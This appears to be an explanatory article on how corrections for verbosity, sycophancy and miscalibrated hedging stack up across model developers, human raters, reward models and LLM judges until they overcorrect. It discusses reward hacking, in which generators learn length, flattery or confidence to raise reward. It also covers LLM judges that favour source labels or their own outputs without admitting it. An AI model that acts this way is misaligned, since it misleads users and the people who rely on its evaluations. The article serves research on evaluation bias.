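# Overcorrection when AI models, human raters and automated judges all adjust for the same bias

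## Where bias is corrected between a model's answer and its score

Large language models have habits that make their answers look better than they are. They pad their answers, agree with users too readily, and express more or less confidence than is warranted. The companies that train the models, the people who rate the answers, and the designers of the automated judges that now do much of the scoring all correct for these habits. Each correction may be sensible on its own, but if each party sizes its correction as though nobody else had made one, together they can outweigh the original bias and skew the scores in the opposite direction.

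Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether cooked rice keeps in the freezer. The developer has trained the model to be brief, so it usually just says that rice keeps for about a month. Occasionally it adds a second sentence telling the user to cool the rice and freeze it soon after cooking, because bacteria multiply in warm rice and reheating may not destroy the toxin they leave behind. A human rater who has been instructed to mark down padding compares the two versions and prefers the shorter one, because the user didn't ask about bacteria. Later an automated judge, whose prompt warns that language models pad their answers, also picks the shorter one. Although this example is invented, all three corrections have real counterparts. Each is a reasonable response to a real problem, but together they remove the sentence the user most needed.

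### From answer to published score

The language model that writes the answer is the *generator*. Its developer first trains it to predict the next word in a lot of text, then usually tunes it on examples of good answers. A question like the one about rice has no answer key, so the developer uses *raters*, people who score answers or say which of two is better.

Raters are too slow and expensive to judge every answer a model produces in training. Developers therefore fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives each answer a number, to the choices the raters have made. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, set out the usual recipe. For a question x, with one answer that the rater chose and one that the rater rejected, the reward model r learns by minimising

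loss = −E[ log σ( r(chosen | x) − r(rejected | x) ) ]

Here E is the average over all the rated pairs, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in reward into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer gets a clearly higher reward than the rejected one. The formula has no term for why the rater chose as they did. If raters picked the one-line answer because it was short, a reward model that rewards shortness will fit the data just as well as one that has learned something about rice.

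In the further training, the generator writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator to raise its expected reward, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole procedure, including the ratings, is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. After enough training, the generator will rarely produce the second sentence about rice.

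An *LLM judge* is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to do the rater's job. It can compare a pair of answers or score a single answer against set criteria (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Justice or Prejudice?*). Either way, it receives an instruction, a question and the material to be judged. Some developers use its verdicts during training as a cheap replacement for human ratings. Saito and colleagues paid about five cents for each GPT-4 verdict and estimated that a human one would cost roughly 75 cents. Other developers use the judge after training to compare finished models. Somebody then combines the verdicts into a published score, often a *win rate*, which is the share of comparisons that a given generator wins.

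### Three biases, and why training can produce them

*Verbosity bias* is a preference for the longer answer when the extra length adds nothing. Models that generate answers have the matching habit of padding them. *Sycophancy* is flattering the user or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth, as when a model endorses a wrong date because the user seemed sure of it. *Miscalibrated hedging* is a mismatch between how confident an answer sounds and how likely it is to be right. The answer can state a guess as fact or add too many disclaimers to a well-known fact.

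Calling any of these a bias requires saying how an unbiased scorer would behave. Long answers are often better, so an unbiased scorer would not give long and short answers the same marks on average. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower standard for reward models, which is that length should not affect the reward when correctness stays the same. For hedging, the paper proposes that a reward model competent at a task should rank a plain correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a plain wrong one. A comparable standard for sycophancy would be that the score of a factual answer does not depend on whether the user already believed it.

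Preference training can produce all three biases because ratings measure quality imperfectly. A rater with a few minutes can see at once that an answer is long, friendly and assured, but checking whether it is true takes work. If those surface features correlate with raters' choices, the reward model can learn them as a shortcut, and the generator's training then reinforces them as strongly as anything else that is rewarded. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Fein and colleagues name it as a potential source of length bias, overconfidence and sycophancy, though these habits may also come from the text a model first learned from. Automated judges can share people's biases. In one set of human comparisons that Saito and colleagues examined, people tended to choose the longer answer, and GPT-4 often chose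 it even when the person had not.

### The places where corrections enter

Developers make the earliest corrections when they train the generator. They can remove padded examples from the training data, add pairs in which the shorter answer wins, or penalize every word over some limit when computing the reward. Anyone working at a later stage can see these corrections only in how the model behaves.

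Next comes the *system prompt*, the text a company places ahead of every conversation, which changes the model's behaviour without retraining. Anthropic publishes its prompts for the Claude apps, and Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the one for Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor. One addition was "Claude keeps responses focused, brief, and concise to avoid overwhelming the person." The next sentence extends this to disclaimers and caveats, so the passage corrects for both length and hedging. The new prompt also has a line against becoming increasingly submissive when a user is abusive, which is at least related to sycophancy.

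Instructions to raters can also correct for bias. The unusually detailed guidelines behind *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, ask raters to score each answer on five scales, including one from succinct to verbose, and then say which answer they prefer and by how much. Raters are mostly not supposed to let length directly affect that preference. They lower an answer's coherence score for irrelevant detail and its correctness score for missing information. But when they consider two answers tied, they are told "you should slightly prefer the shorter one."

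That correction is mild and defensible. It is also *fixed*, meaning that its size was set in advance. The rater applies it the same way whether the answers come from a model that pads everything or from one whose developer has already trained the padding out. In the rice example, a rater who thought the second sentence neither helped nor hurt would have to pick the one-liner. Under the same guidelines, when a question rests on a false premise or has no definite answer, raters should generally prefer the response that points this out, which works against both sycophancy and false confidence.

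Once the ratings are in, engineers can correct the reward model. They can curate the pairs it learns from, or subtract an explicit allowance for length from its scores. Fein and colleagues go inside the model instead. They feed it wordy correct answers and concise correct answers to the same questions, average its internal activations (the long lists of numbers it computes from the text) for each group, and take the difference between the averages. Scaled to unit length, this gives a direction p that roughly stands for wordiness. For any new answer with activations h, they compute

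h′ = h − α(p·h)p

and let the reward model score h′ in place of h. With α = 1 the component along p disappears altogether. The method reduced the biases they targeted for length and hedging, while sycophancy proved harder to isolate in this way.

People write warnings into an LLM judge's prompt much as they do for human raters. *MetaRubric* (October 2026), which concerns rubrics (lists of grading criteria) as a source of training reward, includes a prompt for a panel that supplies reference judgments when the system is considering a change to a rubric. The prompt contains the line "Do not reward generic reassurance or unsupported certainty." A correction can also enter earlier, when someone writes the criteria. *Rubricon* (October 2026) has a prompt for weeding out shallow criteria, including those that reward hedging over making a reasonable assumption and continuing the analysis. Its example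 of a bad criterion is "Labels any assumed values as assumptions." The first prompt guards against too much confidence and the second against too much caution. Either could be right for the models and tasks it was written for, but someone who borrowed a line from each would have little idea whether the combination favored confidence or caution.

In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Soumik tested several more general changes to judging, including a five-part rubric, a requirement to reason step by step before giving a verdict, and running each comparison twice with the order of the answers swapped. None of these reduced verbosity bias in every judge. The judges also differed in their initial bias. When the longer answer added only filler, Llama 3.3-70B clearly favoured it, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. A standard warning that models pad their answers might therefore help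 the Llama judge, but it would push the Claude judge further towards shorter answers.

Last, an analyst can adjust the score after all the verdicts are in. The best-known example is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the benchmark AlpacaEval. It estimates how often a generator would have won if its answers had been as long as its opponent's. If the judge has already discounted length, the adjustment can undo that discount or add to it, depending on how the analyst fits and applies the adjustment.

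### Different teams, different dates

Corrections for bias are harder to track when different groups make them at different times, as can happen even in a fairly ordinary project like *HelpSteer3-Preference*. NVIDIA wrote the guidelines, and two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed the raters. The researchers built their main reward models on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and used them to retrain the same Llama model, which Meta had already tuned to its own preferences. One of the tests of the result, MT-Bench, used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Five organisations therefore influenced what counted as a good length for an answer, and anyone who later reuses the data may add another correction.

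The corrections also change at different times. A set of ratings stays in use for years. The people who run a benchmark have good reason to leave the judge's prompt alone, because changing it would make new scores hard to compare with old ones. System prompts change with nearly every model and sometimes in between. Anthropic published one for Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 and another in January 2026. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, says that prompts have to accommodate changing models and products. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced 4.6, Anthropic added an instruction to give concise answers and removed a rule against describing actions between asterisks. Willison thought the rule was presumably removed because the new model no longer had that habit. So a company can withdraw a correction when it is no longer needed, at least where the same people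 maintain both the model and the prompt, but a rater working from last year's guidelines isn't told that the need has passed.

Outsiders often cannot allow for the earlier corrections because training penalties are seldom fully public. Even Anthropic's published prompts are incomplete. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its rules for ending a conversation, it described instructions that do not appear in the published text. Someone designing a judge at another organisation has only the model's answers and perhaps a general impression that language models are wordy, which may come from models two generations old.

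### Overcorrection, stacking and plain failure

The *raw bias* is the distortion that would exist if nobody corrected for it, and the *net bias* is the distortion left after every correction. For length, net bias counts as positive when the scoring favours padding and negative when it favours brevity at the expense of quality. *Overcorrection* occurs when the net bias has the opposite sign to the raw bias. Corrections are *stacked* when two or more parties correct for the same bias and each sizes its correction as if no one else were correcting.

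Stacking describes how people chose the corrections, while overcorrection describes the outcome, and either can happen without the other. Three stacked corrections may together be too small to remove all of the padding bias. One party can also overcorrect alone. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models penalised long answers after their makers had curated the training data to remove a preference for them. These models sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

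Overcorrection is different from a correction that is too weak or has no effect. A judge may keep choosing padded answers despite a warning in its prompt, leaving the net bias unchanged, or the warning may reduce the bias without eliminating it. These cases can look like overcorrection because the scores still disagree with what careful readers would say, but the remedies are opposite. A team that sees poor agreement and doubles its length penalty, assuming it is too weak, will make the scores worse if the penalty was already too strong.

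## How separate corrections for one bias add up

Call the raw bias b, and suppose that k parties each learn of it and subtract b from the score. What remains is

b − kb = −(k − 1)b

One correction removes the bias. A second leaves an error as large as the original bias but in the opposite direction, and each further correction increases that error by b, the size of the original bias. This formula and the two worked examples below are derivations that use invented numbers, and real corrections may not add up this exactly.

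For example, a generator might report 95% confidence in its answers to one kind of question when only 80% of them are right, so b is 15 points. The developer retrains it to report 80%. The rater has heard that language models are overconfident and subtracts 15 points from their stated confidence, which lowers the 80% to 65%. The LLM judge starts from the rater's figure and, because its prompt contains the same warning, subtracts another 15 points to reach 50%. The answers are now undervalued by 30 points, or (3 − 1) × 15, and would lose to an answer from an undiscounted source that is right only 60% of the time.

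A gap of 15 points is realistic. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks before they started. GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one.

Partial corrections can also overshoot. If the parties remove fractions c₁, c₂, … of the raw bias b, the net bias is b(1 − c₁ − c₂ − …), which changes sign once the fractions add up to more than 1. In the example, three parties who each take off 5 points remove the bias exactly, while three who each take off half of it, 7.5 points, overshoot by 7.5. But none of the parties making the 5-point corrections can see that the total is right. A team that tests its own correction in isolation will find it too weak and may well triple it.

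Risk analysts face a similar problem. In *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, Bogen (1994) examined risk estimates that multiply several uncertain inputs. If an analyst plays safe by entering a high value for every input, the result is more cautious than any of the inputs. For example, with three independent, equally uncertain inputs that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, entering the 95th percentile for each gives roughly the 99.8th percentile of the risk.

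### Correcting only what is left

All the corrections so far have been fixed. A *residual correction* is one whose size depends on a measurement of the bias that earlier corrections have left. If each of k parties removes a fraction f of what it finds, the remaining bias is

(1 − f)^k b

If each party removes 60% of the bias that remains (f = 0.6), the 15 points shrink to 6, then 2.4, then about 1. For any f between 0 and 1, the bias shrinks without changing sign, however many parties correct it. A party overshoots only if it misjudges how much bias is left. With f = 1.2, the 15 points become −3, and a second party making the same mistake turns that into +0.6. The error grows only when f exceeds 2. These results assume that each party corrects once, in turn. Parties that keep readjusting to each other can behave differently.

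The British finance ministry, HM Treasury, applies the same principle to public projects, whose planners tend to be too optimistic. Under its *Optimism Bias* guidance, appraisers start with an upper-bound allowance for optimism, then reduce it by a factor between 0 and 1 according to how far the project has already dealt with the causes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a residual correction for reward models. They consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and compare the rewards for answers that agree with the rewards for answers that correct the user, all drawn from the generator as it was before RLHF. The penalty for agreeing is

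λ = max{ 0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀) }

Here β is how hard training pushes towards high reward, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers, where r is the reward, and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. If agreement earns no advantage, the penalty λ is zero. If it does, subtracting λ brings m₁ down to exactly m₀, so a second team that ran the same calculation on the corrected reward would get λ = 0 and change nothing. With a fixed penalty, the second team would subtract it again. A fixed penalty would also apply where there is nothing to correct. In tests on public reward models, agreement had the higher average reward on only about 30 to 40% of prompts. The calculated penalty is still theoretical, since Shapira and colleagues did not train a generator with it.

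Residual correction requires someone to measure the remaining bias each time, and those measurements are noisy. *Recursive Bias Estimation and L₂ Boosting* (2008) analyzes a procedure that fits a curve, estimates the curve's bias from its residuals, subtracts that estimate and repeats. Under a stated condition on the fitting method, every round lowers the bias but raises the variance, so stopping before the bias is gone can give a more accurate fit. A chain of raters and judges who each estimate the remaining bias from a few hundred examples should face the same trade-off.

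People can do something like this themselves if they get feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 participants guess from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and told them after each of 50 trials whether they were correct. Among those who faced an overconfident AI, the share of correct guesses rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. Those who faced an underconfident AI learned to trust it more than its stated confidence suggested, and did just as well. A rater comparing two answers about frozen rice gets no feedback, and has to rely on a general belief about language models.

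### When a change to the generator stacks with a discount

Whether the developer's correction adds to that of an evaluator (a rater, reward model or LLM judge) depends on what the evaluator responds to. Suppose the evaluator checks the claims that the generator made with 80% confidence and finds that 80% of them were right. The stated confidence matches the accuracy, so the evaluator makes no further correction. Likewise, an evaluator that looks at an answer's actual length or tone, and is neutral towards it, won't mark the answer down for padding that the developer has already removed.

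A *flat discount* is a fixed correction that an evaluator applies because of an answer's source, such as taking 15 points off any answer from a language model. Retraining the generator to correct for the bias doesn't shrink this discount, so the two corrections add up in full. A flat discount doesn't affect comparisons between two answers from the same generator, because it lowers both equally. It does distort absolute scores and comparisons between sources, such as a person's answer against a model's.

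Experiments with labels show that a text's stated source affects how some evaluators judge it. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people and 13 language models which of two passages better matched a given literary style. One passage was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, and the other was by GPT-4. People chose the GPT-4 passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the labels were swapped. The same swap raised the language models' rate from 29.8% to 64.1%. Without labels, the models had split almost evenly. Because the texts were the same, the change in labels alone accounts for the increases of about 14 points for people and 34 for models.

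Labels that don't mention humans can also change scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten LLM judges rate selections of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another language model's about 4.5, regardless of which had made them. Such preferences are easy to miss. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges preferred answers with a human label to those with an LLM label, and ranked answers of unknown origin last, but almost never mentioned the source when explaining their verdicts.

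None of these experiments tested padding or overconfidence, and an evaluator may mark down AI work out of dislike rather than to correct for a bias. The effect also doesn't appear everywhere. In *Know Your Author* (2026), AI labels did not reliably change readers' ratings of short stories, partly because the ratings of readers who disliked AI and those who liked it shifted in opposite directions. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), source labels swayed people's judgments of logical fallacies but hardly affected those of LLMs. Human raters and automated judges may both apply a flat discount, but whether they do, and how large it is, varies with the task and the evaluator.

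The wording of a warning may matter too. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges tools for checking another AI agent's work and added notes to the judges' prompts. In tests on one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note asserting that a fault was present moved the verdicts far more than a note asking the judge to check for it. By analogy, "this model pads its answers" is more likely to work as a flat discount than "see whether anything here could be cut." But inspecting the work doesn't guarantee that a judge will resist a false note. When such a note overturned a correct verdict by one of the two Claude judges, in at least two thirds of cases the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note.

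### What training does with a penalty per word

A penalty per word takes more from a long answer than from a short one, so it doesn't cancel when the two come from the same generator, and training can exploit it. Suppose the quality of an answer of L words is

quality = −(L − 300)²/20000

so that 300 words is ideal. The evaluator adds s points per word, and training maximises quality + sL. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best-scoring length:

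L = 300 + 10000s

A raw bias of s = +0.01 per word leads to answers of 400 words. If the rating guidelines, an explicit length penalty and the judge's prompt each subtract 0.01 per word, and all three feed into the reward, s becomes −0.02 and the best-scoring answer has 100 words. The table shows this alongside the confidence example.

| Full corrections | Confidence error (points) | s per word | Best-scoring length (words) | Quality lost |
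|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +15 | +0.01 | 400 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 2 | −15 | −0.01 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −30 | −0.02 | 100 | 2.0 |

The quality lost is 5000s², so it grows with the square of the net bias. Making two full corrections loses as much quality as making no correction, and making three loses four times as much.

These figures apply only if training goes all the way to the best-scoring length, where any earlier shortening by the developer makes no difference. The starting length matters when training penalises drift from the starting model. Shapira and colleagues use the standard result for that case: the ideal trained generator gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(βr). If the starting lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 words and β is 1, the average length ends up halfway between the starting average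 and the best-scoring length. Under the triple-corrected score, a generator that starts at 400 words finishes at 250, while one that its developer has already trimmed to 300 finishes at 200. If the evaluator is neutral towards length, the trimmed generator stays at 300. The developer's early correction therefore does no harm with a neutral evaluator, but it partly adds to the correction made by an evaluator who penalises length.

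### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that effects add, that everyone knows b, and that zero on the scale really means no bias.

Percentage points are a doubtful unit for adding up corrections to confidence. Li and Steyvers modelled their participants as adjusting in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Lowering confidence from 95% to 80% divides the odds by 4.75, from 19 to 4. If the rater and the judge each divide by 4.75 again, confidence falls to 46% and then to 15%, far below the 50% reached by subtracting 15 points each time. The effect of each extra word may also change with length. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the reward from an uncorrected reward model stops rising much with length beyond roughly 100 tokens, or about 75 English words. If the raw bonus has already faded to nothing at 300 words, a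 single penalty of 0.01 per word will lower the best length to 200, so one party's correction is enough to overcorrect. Corrections can also combine to less than their sum, for instance if a judge reacts no more strongly to two warnings about padding than to one.

The size of b is rarely known, and sometimes even its assumed sign is wrong. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded one answer in each pair and told the judges to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padded answers, but the five 2026 judges penalized them, and all five sometimes rejected the better answer because it was padded. This penalty may itself be a correction learned in training. Correcting every judge by the average bias doesn't help much either. Soumik's verbosity scores, on which +1 means always choosing the longer answer and −1 always the shorter, ranged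 from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, with a mean of 0.18 over five judges. Subtracting that mean from each score would leave Llama at +0.26 and move Claude further from zero, to −0.30.

Confidence varies just as much between generators. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several of them a small chart-reading quiz. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 97.8% and got 84.3% of the questions right. GPT-5.6 Sol was equally confident but got 97.1% right. Claude Fable 5 also got 97.1% right, but its average stated confidence was only 89.3%. Subtracting 15 points from each model's stated confidence would be about right for Gemini, but would underestimate GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 14 points and Fable 5's by 23.

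The point of zero bias is hardest to find for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real information. Suppose an engineer measures a bonus of 0.010 per word, of which 0.004 reflects real information. The raw bias is then only 0.006, and removing the whole bonus leaves s = −0.004 and a best length of 260 words. If three parties each rely on that measurement and subtract 0.010, the best length falls to 60 words.

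## Why people and model judges correct by the wrong amount

People who try to correct a judgment seldom know how large the bias is, so they rely on their beliefs about it. The psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty built this into their *flexible correction model*. Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, give four conditions for a correction. A person has to be willing and able to look for bias, find a possible source, have a theory of which way and how strongly that source pushes, and be willing and able to adjust for it. None of these conditions requires knowing the true size of the bias, so someone who overestimates it will overcorrect. Correcting for a bias that doesn't exist creates one, and correcting in the wrong direction makes the bias worse.

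These theories can be about almost anything. In earlier experiments, Petty and Wegener found that people expect thinking about tropical resorts to make the weather in the American Midwest seem less attractive. People raised their ratings of the Midwest when the experimenters asked them to correct for the resorts without saying in which direction.

### Readers warned about a speaker

Petty and colleagues then tested the model on persuasion. In their first experiment, 120 students at Ohio State University read an interview with a college official and then the official's speech in favour of a compulsory exam for final-year students. In the interview, the official either praised Ohio State's students or compared them unfavourably with those at the University of Michigan, a rival. After the speech, the researchers told half the students not to let "non-speech factors", such as their opinion of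 the speaker, influence their ratings.

Without the instruction, average support for the exam was 0.18 on a standardised scale when the speaker was likable and −0.35 when he wasn't, a marginally significant difference. With the instruction, the averages were −0.07 and 0.23. Taken at face value, these averages mean that readers corrected a bias of 0.53 by 0.83, although Petty and colleagues say more cautiously that the bias disappeared and slightly reversed. The strength of the speaker's arguments mattered just as much with the instruction as without it, so the warned readers seem to have adjusted their opinion at the end rather than weighed the speech more carefully.

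The second experiment, with 56 students, is closer to the problem of stacked corrections. Half the students read a speech proposing the exam for the following year, which gave them reason to read attentively. The others read that the exam was ten years off and had to keep a seven-digit number in mind. Among the distracted students who got no instruction, support on a scale from −16 to +16 averaged 12.14 for the likable speaker and 6.00 for the unpleasant one. Among the attentive students, the averages were 9.00 and 8.43, so careful reading had removed nearly all the bias.

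Telling students not to let their feelings about the speaker interfere had much the same effect on both groups. Across both groups, it raised support for the unpleasant speaker's proposal from 7.21 to 11.64 and lowered support for the likable speaker's from 10.57 to 9.29, though the second change was not significant. The attentive students therefore corrected for a bias they hardly had, and ended up more persuaded by the speaker they disliked. Each of the eight conditions had about seven students, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

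A warning can also fail completely. About midway through the second experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State. Petty and colleagues analysed the students who took part afterwards separately and found that the warning had no effect on them. They suggest that people may not correct for a dislike that is strong and seems justified. A warning might likewise have no effect on a rater who objects to AI writing on principle.

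### Blunt and conditional warnings

A warning can also leave people to decide whether there is anything to correct. *The smell of bias*, a 1998 paper by Diederik Stapel, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz, compared this conditional kind of warning with a blunt one in three studies with 333 students. In the blunt warning, the researchers told students that the context was biasing their judgment and asked them to correct for it, without naming the influence. These students corrected in every condition. In the conditional warning, the researchers asked students to correct if they felt that something might be biasing them. These students corrected when the source of the bias was obvious but not when it was subtle.

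The 1998 paper's findings shouldn't carry much weight until other researchers have reproduced them. University of Groningen (2012) reports that three committees found fraud in 55 of Stapel's publications and indications of fraud in 11 older ones, the earliest from 1996. The 1998 paper falls in the period under suspicion, though that isn't evidence against this particular paper.

Warnings about padding may lead raters to correct by the wrong amount. Raters given a blunt warning may mark down an answer that has no padding, while those told to mark down an answer only if it is padded may leave padding uncorrected because they don't notice it. Neither kind of warning specifies how much to deduct.

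Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke found in a 1994 review that awareness of a bias has no consistent effect. In passages quoted by Econlib (2010), they describe studies in which awareness removed the bias, studies in which people adjusted too little or too much, and studies in which they didn't adjust at all. One of their examples is *priming*, in which thinking about kindness usually leads people to rate a stranger as kinder. When people realised the thought had come to mind for an arbitrary reason, they often rated the stranger as less kind than they otherwise would have.

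Averaging scores across a large group of raters can cancel out errors in opposite directions, but it won't remove an error the raters have in common. Raters who have all read the same guideline are likely to share a theory of the bias, and so to make the same error when they correct for it.

### Raters and text labelled as AI

Experiments on how people rate AI text usually give them a label rather than a warning. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people rated poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale when the poems were attributed to named poets rather than to an AI program. Some of that gap may come from raters favouring the named poets. People who weren't told the source guessed it correctly only 47.3% of the time. They thought a person had written the poem 61% of the time when it was by AI and 55% of the time when it was by a person. Even so, they rated a poem 0.89 points higher when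 they believed a person had written it, though that belief may partly follow from liking the poem. If raters do mark down whatever looks to them like AI writing, they will often mark down a person's work, because they guess the source so poorly.

The size of the discount seems to depend on how noticeable the label is. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), people rated relationship advice, half written by people and half by GPT-4, under labels that were often false. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect on judgments of quality. Nearly a third of the original participants couldn't recall what they had read about authorship. The second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page and added an icon. Advice labelled as AI then averaged 3.60 out of 5, against 3.91 for advice labelled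 as human. Whatever the label, people rated GPT-4's advice about 0.6 points above the human advice, a larger difference than the discount.

Some readers mark down AI-labelled writing because they think it took little effort, not because they are correcting for padding or flattery. Readers in *Know Your Author* estimated that a short story had taken about 148 minutes to write if the label named a human author, and 6 minutes if it named an AI. Those who assumed more effort also enjoyed the story more. Other readers rely on their own ideas of what AI writing looks like, even when the label contradicts them. In *Label Over Logic?*, some participants suspected that AI had written comments labelled as human because the text was too polished, while others took typos or emotional language as signs of a human author.

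These results may not carry over to the people who rate answers for AI developers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites evidence that readers trust AI writing less when they believe human and AI texts are mixed. Raters who compare two answers from language models know that both come from a machine, so marking both down by the same amount would not change which one they prefer.

There is little direct evidence on how raters behave when warned about a specific bias in a model. An obvious experiment would give two groups the same pairs of answers, warn one group that the model pads its answers, and compare both groups' choices with a measure of quality that doesn't depend on length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) collected human ratings to study length, jargon and sycophancy, but its general instructions contain no mention of a bias, only a request to "pay close attention to the content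 and formatting of the responses." The evidence so far that warned raters overcorrect comes mostly from studies in which students judged speakers, strangers and the weather.

### LLM judges given a label or a warning

Source labels also affect how LLM judges rate scientific papers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and changed only the statement about how the authors had used AI. Six AI reviewers then rated the papers from 0 to 10. None gave significantly lower ratings when the statement disclosed AI help with writing, coding or research, but three did when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, took off 0.48 points, or 0.32 if it had to write a review first.

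All six reviewers marked a paper down when the statement said AI had done everything. Gemini 3.8 Flash took off 4.12 points when asked only for a rating, but only 0.51 after writing a review. Doubts about AI-run experiments may be reasonable, but Leysen and colleagues point out that the reviewers lowered their ratings without checking the code or data.

Warnings in a judge's prompt are usually just as general. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to instruct LLM judges to penalise unnecessary length, because such judges prefer longer answers. Developers who follow this advice choose the direction of the correction before measuring their judge's bias, and judges differ widely. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers, added a misleading cue to the worse answer and weakened it in the better one, then counted how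 many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. For length, the share ranged from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 74% for Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically as a judge. For an assertive tone it ranged from 6% to 68%, and for sycophancy from 8% to 50%.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared ways of correcting a judge. It tested three judges on seven biases, with 500 examples of each bias. The standard prompt already told the judge to avoid any potential bias. A second prompt named and described the specific bias. In the third method, self-critique, the judge gave a verdict under the standard prompt, reviewed it for signs of the named bias, then decided again. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for four of the biases, in the order standard prompt / bias named / self-critique.

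| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Confident tone | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |
| Citing authorities | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |

Naming the bias helped a lot with made-up citations. Overall, it raised the score in 13 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias and lowered it in 7. Six of those drops were one point or less, which is at most five answers in 500 and could easily be chance. The largest drop was 1.8 points, in how consistently Claude Opus 4.6 chose the same answer when the order was reversed. Self-critique lowered only one score, gpt-oss-120b's on the same consistency measure.

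The small drops in score on the formatting test aren't signs of overcorrection. The wrong answer in that test always had professional formatting and the right answer was plain text, so a lower score means that the judge chose the formatted answer slightly more often. In the tests for confidence and citations, too, only the wrong answer sounds certain or cites a study. A judge that rejected every confident answer would therefore score 100% on the confidence test, but it would score 50% if the right answer were the confident one in half the pairs. These three tests can show that a warning reduces the original bias, but not whether it causes overcorrection.

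The main measure in Zhou and colleagues' work has the same problem, because they also put most of their cues on the worse answer. To train judges to resist bias, they add cues to the answers the judge should reject, which could teach the judge to penalize the cue itself. Their trained judges largely kept their general accuracy, so any overcorrection was probably limited.

Yin and colleagues' prompts also guard against one error more than the other. The warning about confidence tells the judge not to penalise an answer for expressing doubt. It has no matching instruction about answers that sound sure, though it ends by telling the judge to ignore tone altogether.

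Self-critique worked more like a conditional warning. The review prompt instructed the judge to report bias only if there was "clear, specific evidence" and to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased. Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 mistakes on the citation test under the standard prompt. Naming the bias fixed 62 of them, while self-critique fixed only 28. Typically, the judge recognised during its review that the citation was invented but concluded that it had chosen the answer for its relevance.

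A study of simulated job interviews comes closer to showing a reversal. De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025), in *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B which of two interviews was less likely to be AI-generated, and told them to ignore length. Both judges showed a very small but statistically significant preference for shorter interviews. They more strongly preferred interviews in which each speaker said more at a time. So even if the instruction worked for total length, a closely related bias remained. De Baer and colleagues conclude that the instruction was effective, but they didn't run the judges without it. The preference for shorter interviews may have existed already, or may reflect other differences between the interviews, which came from two models and two generation methods.

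Instructions to avoid bias sometimes have little effect. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told ChatGPT and Gemini that each was the other, which led each to favour its rival. Adding an instruction to be neutral, or neutral and unbiased, barely changed this.

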